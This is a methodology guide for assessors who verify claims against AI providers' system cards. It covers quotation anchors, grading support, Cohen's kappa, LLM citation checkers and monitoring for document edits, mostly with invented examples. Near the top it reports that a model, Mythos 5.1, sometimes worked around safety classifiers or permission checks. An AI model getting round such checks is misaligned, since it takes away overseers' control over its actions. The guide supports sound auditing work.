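In the executive summary of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or permission checks, and then gives a rate. The anchor for the rate could look like this:

| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Document | System card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, PDF dated 1 September 2026 |
| Prefix (32 characters) | "ith permission checks disabled. " |
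| Exact words (59 characters) | "These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" |
| Suffix (32 characters) | ", and were aimed at completing t" |
| Page | 4 |
| Position in the text of that page | Start 17, end 76 |
| Words to compare separately | "fewer than", "0.01%" |

The prefix starts in the middle of "with" because the program counts back exactly 32 characters. It also crosses a page break, between "permission" and "checks". A simple text extraction inserts the page number 3 and three web addresses there, so an assessor who skipped the clean-up in step 1 would have stored part of a web address as the prefix.

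The assessor should also store the sentence before the quotation, because a reader who sees only the quotation can't tell which rare events "These" refers to.

The table cell comes from a table in Norvale's card, and both the card and the table are invented:

**Table 12. Harmful requests refused, by test (%)**

| Model | Single-message test | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Norvale 2 | 95.0 | 71.0 |
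| Norvale 3 | 98.0 | 80.0 |

For the number in the bottom-right cell, the assessor would store the table's caption, the row heading "Norvale 3", the column heading "Longer conversations", the unit (%), the value 80.0 and its position (second row and second column of results).

Now suppose that each provider publishes a new version of its card. The edits below are all invented, including those to Anthropic's card.

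| Passage | After a harmless reformatting | After a one-digit change |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in Anthropic's card | A larger font moves it to page 5 and puts a line break after "fewer". **Result:** same words, new page. | "0.01%" becomes "0.1%". **Result:** passage found, number changed, sent to a person. |
| Cell in Norvale's table | A new column for coding requests appears before "Longer conversations". **Result:** same headings and value, new position. | 80.0 becomes 90.0. **Result:** cell found, value changed, sent to a person. |

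After the reformatting, the sentence's page number and position are no longer correct, but the exact words still match because step 2 turns the line break into a space. After the digit changes, the exact search fails. The approximate search then finds a passage in which 58 of the 59 characters are unchanged, a similarity of 98%. A program that checked only similarity would accept this passage, but step 6 detects the changed number.

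The number in the table cell is a poor anchor on its own. If the program searched Norvale's card for "80.0" after the edit, it might find the same figure in an unrelated table and report that nothing had changed. The cell's position alone would be just as misleading, because after the reformatting the second column of results contains the new figures for coding requests.

### Tables, charts, scans and video

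Text extraction usually damages tables. The last row of Norvale's table might come out as "Norvale 3 98.0 80.0", with nothing to show which test each number belongs to. The assessor therefore has to record the heading of each number's column, along with any heading that covers several columns, such as "With safety filter" above three tests. The record should also include the caption, which often contains the unit or a note such as "lower is better", and the explanation of any dash in a cell, since a dash could mean zero or that the provider didn't run the test.

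Assessors should never turn a table cell into a sentence and put quotation marks around it. Singh's audit lost one of its 17 claims to this mistake. A program can find a cell more easily in a web page than in a PDF, because each cell has its own place in the page's code. W3C also allows one selector to refine another, so a program can find the table by its caption and then find the cell inside it.

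Charts are harder to cite because their numbers may not exist as text. If the provider printed a value above each bar, the assessor can record it with the figure number, caption, axis labels and the name of the bar. Otherwise the assessor has to measure the bar and say so. On a chart whose axis runs from 0 to 100% over 500 pixels, each pixel represents 0.2 percentage points, so an error of three pixels shifts the reading by 0.6 points. The assessor should therefore write "about 80%, read from the chart" rather than "80.2%", which is more precise than the method allows. The record should also include a picture of the chart, with the coordinates of the part the assessor used.

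A text comparison can miss a change to a chart. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. If those labels were part of an image, a program comparing extracted text would find no difference in the figures, even though the results were now attributed to a different configuration. Anthropic did list this correction in its changelog.

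Extraction tools usually leave footnotes at the bottom of the page, where they can interrupt a sentence that continues on the next page. They may also attach a footnote marker to the number before it, so that "98.0" with footnote 3 becomes "98.03". The assessor should check every quoted number that has a footnote against the page image. The footnote's text needs its own anchor, because providers often put test conditions there.

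Scanned pages contain only a picture of the text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can produce a text version but may confuse similar shapes such as 3 and 8. The record should label the words as a transcription, identify the area of the page they came from and include the name of whoever checked them. System cards are rarely scans, but they may contain screenshots of conversations with a model, which need the same treatment.

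Companies also make claims in launch videos. W3C recommends identifying a part of a video by a time range, such as `t=30,60` for the part from 30 to 60 seconds. If the company later cuts ten seconds from the start, the recorded times will be ten seconds off, so the assessor should also store the spoken words and a copy of the file. Someone has to listen to the video to check any numbers, because automatic captions can confuse words that sound alike, such as "fifteen" and "fifty".

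Quotations with omissions need an anchor for each fragment, together with the complete passage from the first fragment to the last. Checking only that the fragments exist can miss a change in meaning. Zhang and colleagues accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if it had at least two fragments of ten or more characters and these all appeared in the cited section in the right order. They ignored shorter fragments. If Norvale wrote "Norvale 3 does not reliably refuse harmful requests in longer conversations", the quotation "Norvale 3 does … refuse harmful requests in longer conversations" would pass that test while reversing the meaning.

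The rule made little difference to the results, because most models hardly ever used an ellipsis. An assessor's program should be stricter. It should limit the length of the gap, check even the shortest fragment, and show the omitted words to a person.

### Two ways for an AI system to quote

An assessor with hundreds of claims to check may want a language model to find the quotations. The model can either choose a passage for ordinary software to copy from the stored text or write out the quotation itself.

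Anthropic's API offers the copying method. According to *Citations*, the manual for the feature, the software divides a PDF or plain text into sentences. Claude then answers with citations in a standard format, and the software converts each one into the quoted text and its location. Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted words as generated text, so Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) inferred in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* that the model outputs only an identifier for each passage.

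In the May 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Citations*, the company says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. This rules out invented quotations, as long as the assessor uses the text that the software returns and not a version that Claude retypes in its answer. But the guarantee has limits that matter for system cards:

- The quotation matches the extracted text, which may differ from the page if the extraction went wrong.
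- For a PDF, the software gives only page numbers, and the end number isn't included. A range from 5 to 6 means page 5 alone. The assessor still has to find the position on the page.
- Claude can't cite images or scanned pages, so most charts are out of reach.
- If someone asks for several figures at once, the API doesn't guarantee a citation for each of them.

Even copied text needs a comparison that ignores spaces at either end. An example in the May copy of the manual pairs "The grass is green.", which has 19 characters, with a range of 20 characters, because the range includes the space after the full stop. A program that compared the two strictly would have reported an error. Anthropic has since added the space to the quotation in its example.

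At the French company Pleias, Langlais and colleagues trained two small models, which anyone can download, to write each quotation inside the answer, between reference tags similar to Wikipedia's. They wanted quotations to contain only the relevant words, and complained that some of Anthropic's ran to a whole paragraph and that Anthropic hadn't published its rule for dividing the text. Anthropic's current manual gives the rule, but Claude can still join several sentences into one long citation, and it can't quote less than a sentence unless the assessor divides the text into smaller pieces.

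To discourage false quotations, Langlais and colleagues removed every invented one from an initial set of 4,000 training examples. They trained a larger model on that set, used it to produce the examples for the final models, and filtered those examples too. This probably makes invented quotations rarer, but it can't rule them out. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, which compares the two methods, also concludes that Pleias's system can't fully guarantee a perfect match with the source. Langlais and colleagues' evaluation measured how often the models answered correctly, not how often the quotations were exact. The models can process only 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) at a time, so an assessor would have to give them a system card in small pieces.

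| Question | Software copies the passage | Model writes the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the words match the extracted text? | Yes, by design | Only if a program confirms it |
| Can it quote part of a sentence? | Only if the assessor divides the text that finely | Yes |
| Does every claim get a quotation? | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Does the quotation support the claim? | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

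For an assessment, copying is the better default, because an altered quotation can mislead readers, which is worse than wasting their time with an overlong one. Copying also works without Anthropic's feature. The programmer Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing the general pattern as Deterministic Quoting, but warns that building it takes fairly sophisticated prompts and code. A basic version for a single system card is easier. The assessor numbers every sentence, asks the model to reply only with numbers, and has a program print the matching sentences. If the assessor wants shorter quotations, the model can suggest a cut, and the program can check that the remaining words are still one unbroken passage from the original.

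### How often models alter quotations

The best recent models rarely get a quotation wrong when someone tells them to copy it exactly. In the study of medical questions by Zhang and colleagues, the models wrote the quotations themselves, and a program then looked for each one in the section of the guidelines that the model had cited. These are the results for seven of the 14 models:

| Model | Exact match | Match under relaxed rules |
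|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The other seven scored between 94.5% and 99.7% under the relaxed rules, which ignored differences in capitalization, spacing, dash type and similar details, and allowed an ellipsis. The choice of rules greatly affected the weaker models' scores. Haiku 4.5 appears to get more than half its quotations wrong under the strict rules but fewer than a third under the relaxed ones.

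A quotation can fail to match even if the model didn't invent it. The model may have changed a word, or copied a real sentence but cited the wrong section. The percentages therefore give the share of quotations that a program couldn't confirm, and the share that were made up is probably lower.

If an assessor asked GPT-5.4 for 300 quotations and it did as well as in the study, about eight would fail the check. Opus 5 had no failures in 1,065 quotations, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3% if each quotation is treated as an independent trial. System cards may also be harder to quote than the medical guidelines in the study, which the researchers had already converted to clean text, with tables and figures transcribed.

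Small models had similar trouble in an earlier test, reported in *SEER*. On one task, the three worst models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, returned passages that weren't in the transcript 12.3% to 16.3% of the time. When the prompt instead asked models to highlight passages, the rate was 5% or less for every model tested that way. The researchers ignored differences in punctuation and capitalization, so these figures leave out some small alterations.

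Asking another language model to check the quotations is a poor substitute for a text search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could tell when a legal citation led to the wrong page. Some of the passages contained a word-for-word quotation, which should have made the error easy to find. In 92% of the hard cases of this kind that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the cited page. In one of them, GPT-5 justified its verdict by writing that the case "explicitly says" something that wasn't on the page.

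A text search would have caught nearly all of those missed errors with almost no effort. It makes sense to have a model suggest quotations, a program confirm the words, and people review the altered passages and judge whether each quotation supports the claim.

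## Testing whether the passage supports the claim

A quotation can match the archived copy exactly and still mislead. A text search can't detect this, so someone has to compare the meaning of the passage with that of the claim.

### Six ways a true quotation misleads

The table shows six common failures in the buyer's guide. Norvale and its words are invented, but each quotation is exact.

| Failure | Norvale's words | Claim in the guide |
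|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "In English, Norvale 3 refused 97% of requests for malware." | Norvale 3 refuses 97% of requests for malware. |
| Different model variant | "Norvale 3 Max scored 88% on the law exam." | Norvale 3 scored 88% on the law exam. |
| Best of several attempts reported as typical | "Norvale 3 solved 26 of 40 hacking exercises, with up to ten attempts at each." | Norvale 3 typically solves 65% of hacking exercises. |
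| Plan read as an act | "An outside firm will test Norvale 3 for election misuse." | An outside firm has tested Norvale 3 for election misuse. |
| Safeguards removed | "With the safety filter off, Norvale 3 answered 120 of 400 dangerous requests." | Customers can get answers to 30% of dangerous requests. |
| Caveat elsewhere | "Norvale 3 answered 91% of the medical questions correctly." (Appendix: "A third of the medical questions were in the training data.") | Norvale 3 knows enough medicine to answer 91% of exam questions. |

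A best-of-ten score can be much higher than the success rate on a single attempt. Suppose Norvale 3 has a 10% chance of solving any exercise on a single attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so with ten attempts at each exercise it will solve about 65% of them at least once. A customer who lets it try each exercise only once will see it solve about 10%.

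A careful reader could catch most of these errors from the quoted sentence alone. But Norvale put the caveat about training data in an appendix, so a reviewer who sees only the quotation will probably approve the claim.

When language models choose the quotations, the most common fault is that the claim contains a detail missing from the quotation. Zhang and colleagues sorted the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 whose quotations were genuine but did not fully support them. In 347, the model had added something. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the attached quotation recommended aspirin without giving a starting time. Another 40 claims overstated the strength of a recommendation, nine applied a recommendation to too many patients, and five presented an association as a cause.

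People also cite descriptions as if they were recommendations. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a research team that ran three focus groups and cited an earlier study as recommending that number. The study had only counted how many groups other researchers used, which ranged from 1 to 96. The study's researchers later checked 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had presented a description as advice. An assessor makes the same mistake by treating Norvale's account of what it usually does as a promise.

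### Reviewing a claim

The reviewer starts with a claim, its source passage and the archived copy:

1. Read the whole section around the passage, with its footnotes, table captions and description of the test. Then search the rest of the document for the name of the test, since a caveat may be in an appendix.
2. Split the claim into its parts (model, test, conditions, number and tense) and look for each one in the passage.
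3. Mark the support as full, partial, none or contradictory.
4. Write down the reason in a sentence or two, naming any part of the claim that the passage doesn't support.
5. Give the same material to a second reader, without the first reader's verdict or reason.
6. Calculate how often the two agree before they discuss anything. Then let them settle their differences, and keep both original verdicts in the record.

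The grades below all apply to the same passage, "Norvale 3 refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our single-message test."

| Grade | When to use it | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The passage supports every part | Norvale 3 refused 98% of harmful requests in Norvale's single-message test. |
| Partial | It supports some parts and conflicts with none | Norvale 3 refused 98% of harmful requests in that test, up from 95% for Norvale 2. |
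| None | It supports no part and conflicts with none | Norvale tested Norvale 3 for election misuse. |
| Contradictory | It conflicts with at least one part | Norvale 3 refused every harmful request in that test. |

Partial support is often easy to fix. Norvale's card has a table with the 95% figure for Norvale 2, so the assessor can add that cell as a second source passage to support the claim fully. When no such passage exists, the assessor has to narrow the claim.

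Some grading schemes give the same grade to claims that are absent from the source and claims that the source contradicts. *SemanticCite* (2025), for example, labels both "unsupported". Combining them can badly distort a summary. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took the claims of three automated research systems that compete with their own and checked them against the underlying sources, code and experiments. Of 344 checks, 14 found a mismatch and 172 could not be settled because records were missing. Counting both as failures gives a failure rate of 54%, but only 4% of the checks found a mismatch.

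*SemanticCite* also has a grade for uncertain cases. Its example is a claim that vitamin D prevents all cases of osteoporosis, cited to a source that describes varying effectiveness. The source appears to plainly contradict the claim, and an "uncertain" grade makes it too easy for a tired reviewer to avoid saying so. It is better to choose the closest of the four grades and explain the doubt in the written reason.

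Checking a claim that a document omits something requires searching the whole document, not just one passage. *Peerify* (2026), which tests how well software checks reviewers' claims about scientific papers, counts a claim that a paper lacks some comparison as supported if the comparison is missing.

### Measuring agreement between two readers

Two readers who approve almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement they reached with the agreement expected by chance:

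κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two readers grade 100 claims from the guide, and the assessor reduces the grades to "full" and "less than full":

| | Second reader: full | Second reader: less than full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reader: full** | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| **First reader: less than full** | 5 | 10 | 15 |
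| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The readers agreed on 90 claims, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Each marked 85% of the claims as full. If they had graded at random in those proportions, their expected agreement would have been 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

That is much less impressive than 90% because, in the table, at least one reader doubted 20 of the claims, but both doubted only 10 of those. If each reader had marked half the claims as full, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Since kappa depends on the mix of claims, the assessor should publish the table as well as the result. With all four grades, weighted kappa is more suitable because confusing full with partial support is less serious than confusing full support with contradiction.

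By a common convention, kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as substantial agreement. Zhang and colleagues report 0.85 for two people who graded 70 medical claims without seeing the software's verdicts. Both graders were also co-authors, so they probably knew the grading rules unusually well. Finer distinctions are harder to agree on. When Liu and colleagues asked two annotators to sort faulty citations into nine kinds of error, kappa was 0.76 on a sample of 15 and 0.63 on another of 49.

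Two readers can also agree and both be wrong, for example because they missed the same footnote. A machine-learning expert reviewed the labels that Liu's annotators had agreed on, and confirmed all of them in the larger sample but only 83% in the smaller one.

### How often citations fail to support their statements

The longest record of citation errors comes from medical journals, where researchers have checked since the 1980s whether cited articles support the statements attributed to them. These researchers call each such statement a quotation, even if it copies none of the article's words.

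*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 of these studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updated the estimate to 16.9%, using 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. About half of the errors were major, which usually means the source doesn't support the statement at all. A typical minor error is to write "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

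The figure is lower because the method changed, not because authors became more careful. Many of the original studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although articles cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. For the update, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations where it was missing and divided by that instead. When they applied the new method to the 28 older studies, the rate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%. They found no improvement in accuracy over about four decades.

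*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) shows how much the error rate depends on the unit used to calculate it. The same kind of data gave 24 errors per 100 references but an error rate of 14.5% per quotation. An assessor who reports an error rate should therefore say whether it is per claim or per footnote.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain. The rate was 12.7% in the studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the rest. They calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

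For text written by AI, the published rates vary even more:

- **Medical answers.** *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of the answers from seven language models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.
- **Biomedical research questions.** In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), the cited papers fully supported 41% of the claims for DeepSeek-V4, the best of three models. Another 46% had partial support.
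- **Web research reports.** Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models. For 12 of them, more than 94% of the links worked, but the linked pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. One of the other two models managed just 24%.
- **Other tests of research agents.** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

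Part of the spread comes from the unit of measurement. If one statement in ten lacks support, an answer with ten statements has about a 65% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement, so a rate per answer looks far worse than a rate per statement.

The true level of support was probably higher than these studies' figures suggest, because of the methods used. The judges in *OpenBioRQ* were language models that read only the title and abstract of each paper, so they could have missed support in the full text. Onweller and colleagues' program attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the citation may not have been meant to support. A language model then gave a pass or fail, and any doubt counted as a fail.

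One of their findings is harder to attribute to differences in method, because they used the same method throughout. As they let the models make more searches and other tool calls, from 2 up to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links and topics were nearly always right at every level, so a reader who checked only those would have missed the decline.

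AI research systems make many of their mistakes when they write up their findings. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. In one of them, AI-Q, the coordinating agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. An assessor who uses such a system should check the finished claim against the provider's document, not the system's notes.

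### How software judges support

The older method uses an entailment model, a fairly small model that assigns one of three labels to a passage and a claim. The labels are "entailment" (the claim follows from the passage), "contradiction" (the two conflict) and "neutral" (neither applies), with no label for partial support.

Standard entailment models also do poorly on long technical texts. In *Peerify*, BART-MNLI graded 51% of the claims correctly when given the three most relevant extracts from a paper. Its macro-F1, which weights rare and common grades equally, was only 0.23 out of 1, so most of its correct answers probably came from one or two common grades.

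A newer method is to ask a large language model for a verdict and a reason. These judges can use all four grades and follow written rules, but they have biases. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight of them on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The judges caught at least 86% of the errors the researchers had planted, even of the subtlest kinds, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the claims that the source did support. A judge's price did not reliably predict its accuracy.

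A judge's verdict can be right even when its explanation is wrong. In the study by Liu and colleagues, eight models were very good at separating correct citations from incorrect ones, with macro-F1 scores of at least 0.89, partly because nearly half of the incorrect citations came with passages unrelated to the claim, which are easy to spot. The models were much worse at identifying the fault, scoring 0.28 to 0.53 for recognising that a claim was too general and 0.19 to 0.43 for recognising partial evidence. The assessor should treat a flag as a reason to check the citation again and should not copy the model's explanation into the record.

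It also helps to know how a claim relates to its passage. Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*, built a benchmark in which a model has to find the source sentences for each sentence of a text and then label the relationship. The main labels are quotation, compression and inference, with a fourth for cases such as negation. For Norvale's sentence about 980 refusals, they would look like this:

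| Relationship | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "Norvale 3 refused 980 of the 1,000 harmful requests" | Whether the words match and the cut is fair |
| Compression | Norvale 3 refused nearly all harmful requests in a single-message test | Whether the summary dropped a condition |
| Inference | Norvale 3 failed to refuse 20 of the harmful requests | Whether the reasoning holds |

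Inference was the hardest of the three types for GPT-4o. Even with the most relevant sentences already picked out, it recognised only 299 of 672 inferences and labelled 311 as compression. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do better. People find the task difficult too, and Zhu's annotators agreed less about the type of relationship (kappa of 0.49 to 0.62) than about which sentences were the source (0.60 to 0.74). If a claim might involve a step of reasoning, it is safer to treat it as an inference and write the step down.

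### How accurate current checkers are

LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark, contains tens of thousands of claims that people have checked against a source text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports the best average so far, 79.5%, for a system that combines three models. The figure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the system approved (81.9%) and the share of unsupported claims it caught (77.2%). Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they accept that its lead of 0.06 percentage points over the best single model is too small to mean anything.

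The system was less accurate on longer source texts, scoring 81.0% on those with fewer than 200 words and 77.4% on those with 800 or more. On news articles paired with summaries of several sentences, it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. A 200-page system card could easily contain 60,000 words, so a checker given a whole card may be less accurate than it was in these tests. It is better to supply the source passage with its section and footnotes.

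*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, reports a more encouraging result for a narrower task, in which judges only had to decide whether individual facts were consistent with a human reference. The best judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.88, and the others reached 0.77 to 0.79.

Two checkers with the same overall accuracy can make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a cheap model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8% and Jev's was 73.3%, but Astra wrongly approved 28 of the 198 unsupported claims and Jev wrongly approved 46. Approving an unsupported claim is the worse mistake in an assessment that will publicly accuse or praise a company, so the assessor needs to know the rates of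 wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

### A worked example with 400 claims

Suppose an assessment contains 400 claims and 10% of them are unsupported. A checker catches 90% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported** | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| **Supported** | 18 | 342 | 360 |
| **Total** | 54 | 346 | 400 |

A third of the flags (18 of 54) are false alarms. An assessor who deleted every flagged claim would lose 18 supported ones, so someone has to read all 54, which is still much less work than reading all 400. About 1.2% of the approved claims are unsupported, compared with 10% of all 400.

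The checker in this example is better than the ones in the published tests. When Hobbs and Hinson ran a leading general-purpose model alone on about 3,000 claims, it caught 79.5% of the unsupported claims and approved 79.7% of the supported ones. At those rates, a checker run on the same 400 claims would catch about 32 unsupported claims, miss 8 and wrongly flag 73 supported ones. A person would have to read all 105 flagged claims, seven in ten of which would be false alarms. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop taking the flags seriously.

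Spot checks are unlikely to find the bad claims that the checker approved. A person who reread a random 50 of the 346 approved claims in the table would have about a 47% chance of finding even one of the four bad ones. The assessor should therefore have people review every claim that affects a score, a grade or a headline, whatever the checker's verdict, but random checks are enough for the rest.

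Reviewers shouldn't know which claims the checker flagged, as they would if they received only those. Mixing the 54 flagged claims with 50 approved ones, in random order, hides the checker's verdicts, and the approved claims also serve as the spot check. The reviewers then read 104 claims, about a quarter of the total.

A second, different checker can show which claims most need human review. Astra and Jev disagreed on 75 of 495 claims, and Jev was right in 41 of those cases. Running both on 400 claims would cost less than $4 at the prices Do Rosario and Atef report. People should make the final decision on the disputed claims. In the study by Leung and colleagues, six models helped to label the data. On the claims where they disagreed about factual support, each matched the human verdict only 43% to 67% of the time. Comparing two checkers won't reveal the errors they share.

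The assessor also needs to measure the checker's error rates on provider documents, since the published rates come from other kinds of text. Hand-grading 100 claims may not be enough. If 10 of them are unsupported and the checker catches 9, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The assessor can add more unsupported claims by altering supported ones, for instance by changing the model's name or removing a condition. These planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the assessor should treat the resulting catch rate as a best case.

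## Detecting later edits and deciding what they change

A correct assessment can become wrong within a week of publication if the provider edits a document it relies on. The assessor therefore has to keep comparing the live document with the archived copy, and needs rules for what to do with a claim when the two differ.

### Three levels of monitoring

A monitor is a program that fetches a document on a schedule and compares it with the previous copy. It can compare file hashes, the cleaned text of the page, or only the source passages.

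Comparing hashes takes little effort, and if they match, the file hasn't changed. If they differ, the assessor knows only that something in the file has changed, and on a web page the change is often irrelevant.

On 27 August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated its GPT-5.5 system card, but OpenAI had only added a post about the Hugging Face incident to the suggested reading at the bottom of the page. On 9 September, ConductAtlas (2026) reported another update after OpenAI put two newer posts in the same list. Including the mistaken report of 4 September, there were three reported updates in two weeks, none of which changed the description of GPT-5.5.

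According to its *Methodology*, when a hash changes, ConductAtlas compares the text to rule out trivial differences, such as automatically generated page elements. The reading list probably got through this check because it is ordinary text. ConductAtlas rated both changes as low severity and called the August one routine. But its summary of the September change made a new error, saying that OpenAI had removed three posts when one had only moved from first place to third.

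A bigger problem is that the page links to the system card instead of containing it. The page has only nine or ten sentences, depending on the reading list, and a monitor that watched it alone would miss a changed test result in the card.

Comparing cleaned text avoids most false alarms. Open Terms Archive, a free system for tracking companies' terms of use, cleans each page in three steps, according to its *Main concepts*. It first selects the part of the page that contains the terms, leaving out menus, footers and cookie banners. It then removes leftovers such as advertisements and internal links, and finally filters out details that change constantly, such as tracking codes in links. It records a new version only if the remaining text has changed. A rule that selected only the main text of the GPT-5.5 page would probably have prevented all three false alarms.

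Cleaning can also remove too much. A rule that deletes dates may hide a new "Updated" line, and a rule that selects the main column may leave out the footnotes. Open Terms Archive keeps the original capture, so its maintainers can fix a bad rule and extract the text again.

The narrowest check uses the stored anchors to look only for the source passages. It shows directly which claims an edit affects, but it misses a new caveat elsewhere in the document. Suppose that on 10 April Norvale adds a note to the appendix of its card saying "We counted evasive answers as refusals." The passage check finds no change because the sentence about 980 refusals stays the same, but the guide's claim that Norvale 3 refused 98% of harmful requests needs a new review.

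A passage check doesn't work for an absence claim, because there is no source passage to check. If Norvale added refusal rates for Hindi, only a comparison of the whole text would show that the guide's statement about other languages was out of date.

| Level | What it shows | Typical false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Whether anything in the file changed | New suggested reading | A change in another file, such as a chart image or linked PDF |
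| Cleaned text | Which sentences the provider added, removed or altered | Columns that the software extracts in a new order | Text inside images, and anything the cleaning removed |
| Source passage | Which quotations changed | A harmless change of spelling | New caveats, and anything that affects an absence claim |

The three checks work best in that order. If the card's hash is unchanged, the monitor can stop. Otherwise it compares the text and then the passages, and a person reads every sentence that the provider added or removed. This is usually quick for a system card, because most edits affect only a few lines.

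### Comparing two versions

A text comparison program, or diff, splits both versions into pieces. It finds the longest series of pieces that appear in both versions in the same order, then marks everything else as deleted or added. Sentences are usually the best pieces to compare in a provider document. If the program compares lines instead, one extra word near the top of a PDF can shift the line breaks and make a whole paragraph look new. After finding a changed sentence, the program can compare the old and new versions word by word.

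Moved text often causes mistakes. If Norvale moves a paragraph from Section 4 to Section 7, the program reports one deletion and one addition, and a hurried reader may notice only the deletion. The program should therefore search the added text for every deleted sentence before reporting it as deleted. Someone still has to read a moved sentence in its new place. The same sentence about 980 refusals would describe a different test if it appeared under the heading "Results with the safety filter off".

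Providers can also replace a PDF without changing its address or the page that links to it. OpenSanctions' *Change detection*, a guide for programmers who collect public data, recommends having the program check something such as the version date or content hash, and flag any value that nobody has acknowledged for human review. An assessor can do the same with a list of the hashes already reviewed. Re-exporting an unchanged document may change its hash, for instance because the file contains its own creation time, so the reviewer should start with the text comparison.

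A redirect can look like a major edit. When Norvale releases Norvale 4, it might redirect the old card's address to the new card. A monitor that followed the redirect without recording it would compare two different models' cards and report that Norvale had rewritten nearly everything. The monitor should save the final address at every check and flag the page for review when that address changes.

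An error message or a bot check can look like the deletion of a whole document, so the assessor should try again later, from another network, before writing that a provider has withdrawn anything. Manusights (2026), which monitors academic journals' requirements for authors, states the general rule: "A detected difference is not yet a changed rule." Its monitor opens a task for a reviewer and never updates the published data automatically.

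### How often to check

Suppose a provider makes an edit and reverses it after d hours, and the monitor checks every D hours. The chance of detecting the edit is d/D if d is less than D, and 100% otherwise. Daily checks therefore have a 2/24 chance, or about 8%, of detecting an edit that lasts two hours.

| Time between checks | Edit lasting 2 hours | Edit lasting 12 hours | Edit lasting 2 days |
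|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 hours | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 8% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 week | 1% | 7% | 29% |

An assessor checking weekly would have had at most a 17% chance of seeing the change to the Astra hallucination rate, which was reversed within 29 hours. The formula also applies to a document's first wording. If a provider corrects a launch post two hours after publishing it, an assessor who checks daily has an 8% chance of saving the original.

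The formula assumes that the edit could start at any time relative to the checks, which may be wrong if the monitor always runs at the same hour. ConductAtlas says it makes most of its captures at about 06:00 UTC, although its captures of the GPT-5.5 page are recorded at just after midnight UTC. Those times are 11 pm and 5 pm in California in summer. Neither schedule would catch an edit that a Californian company made at 10 am and reversed at 4 pm, even though the formula gives a 25% chance. Checking at a random time each day solves this.

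Unless the provider reverses the edit first, the next check will find it, leaving only the time of the edit uncertain. The monitor should log every check, including those that find no change, because the edit must have come after the last check that found the text unchanged. With daily checks, an assessor can then write that Norvale changed a sentence between 06:00 on 20 April and 06:00 on 21 April, but not that it did so on 21 April.

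### Estimating how often a document changes

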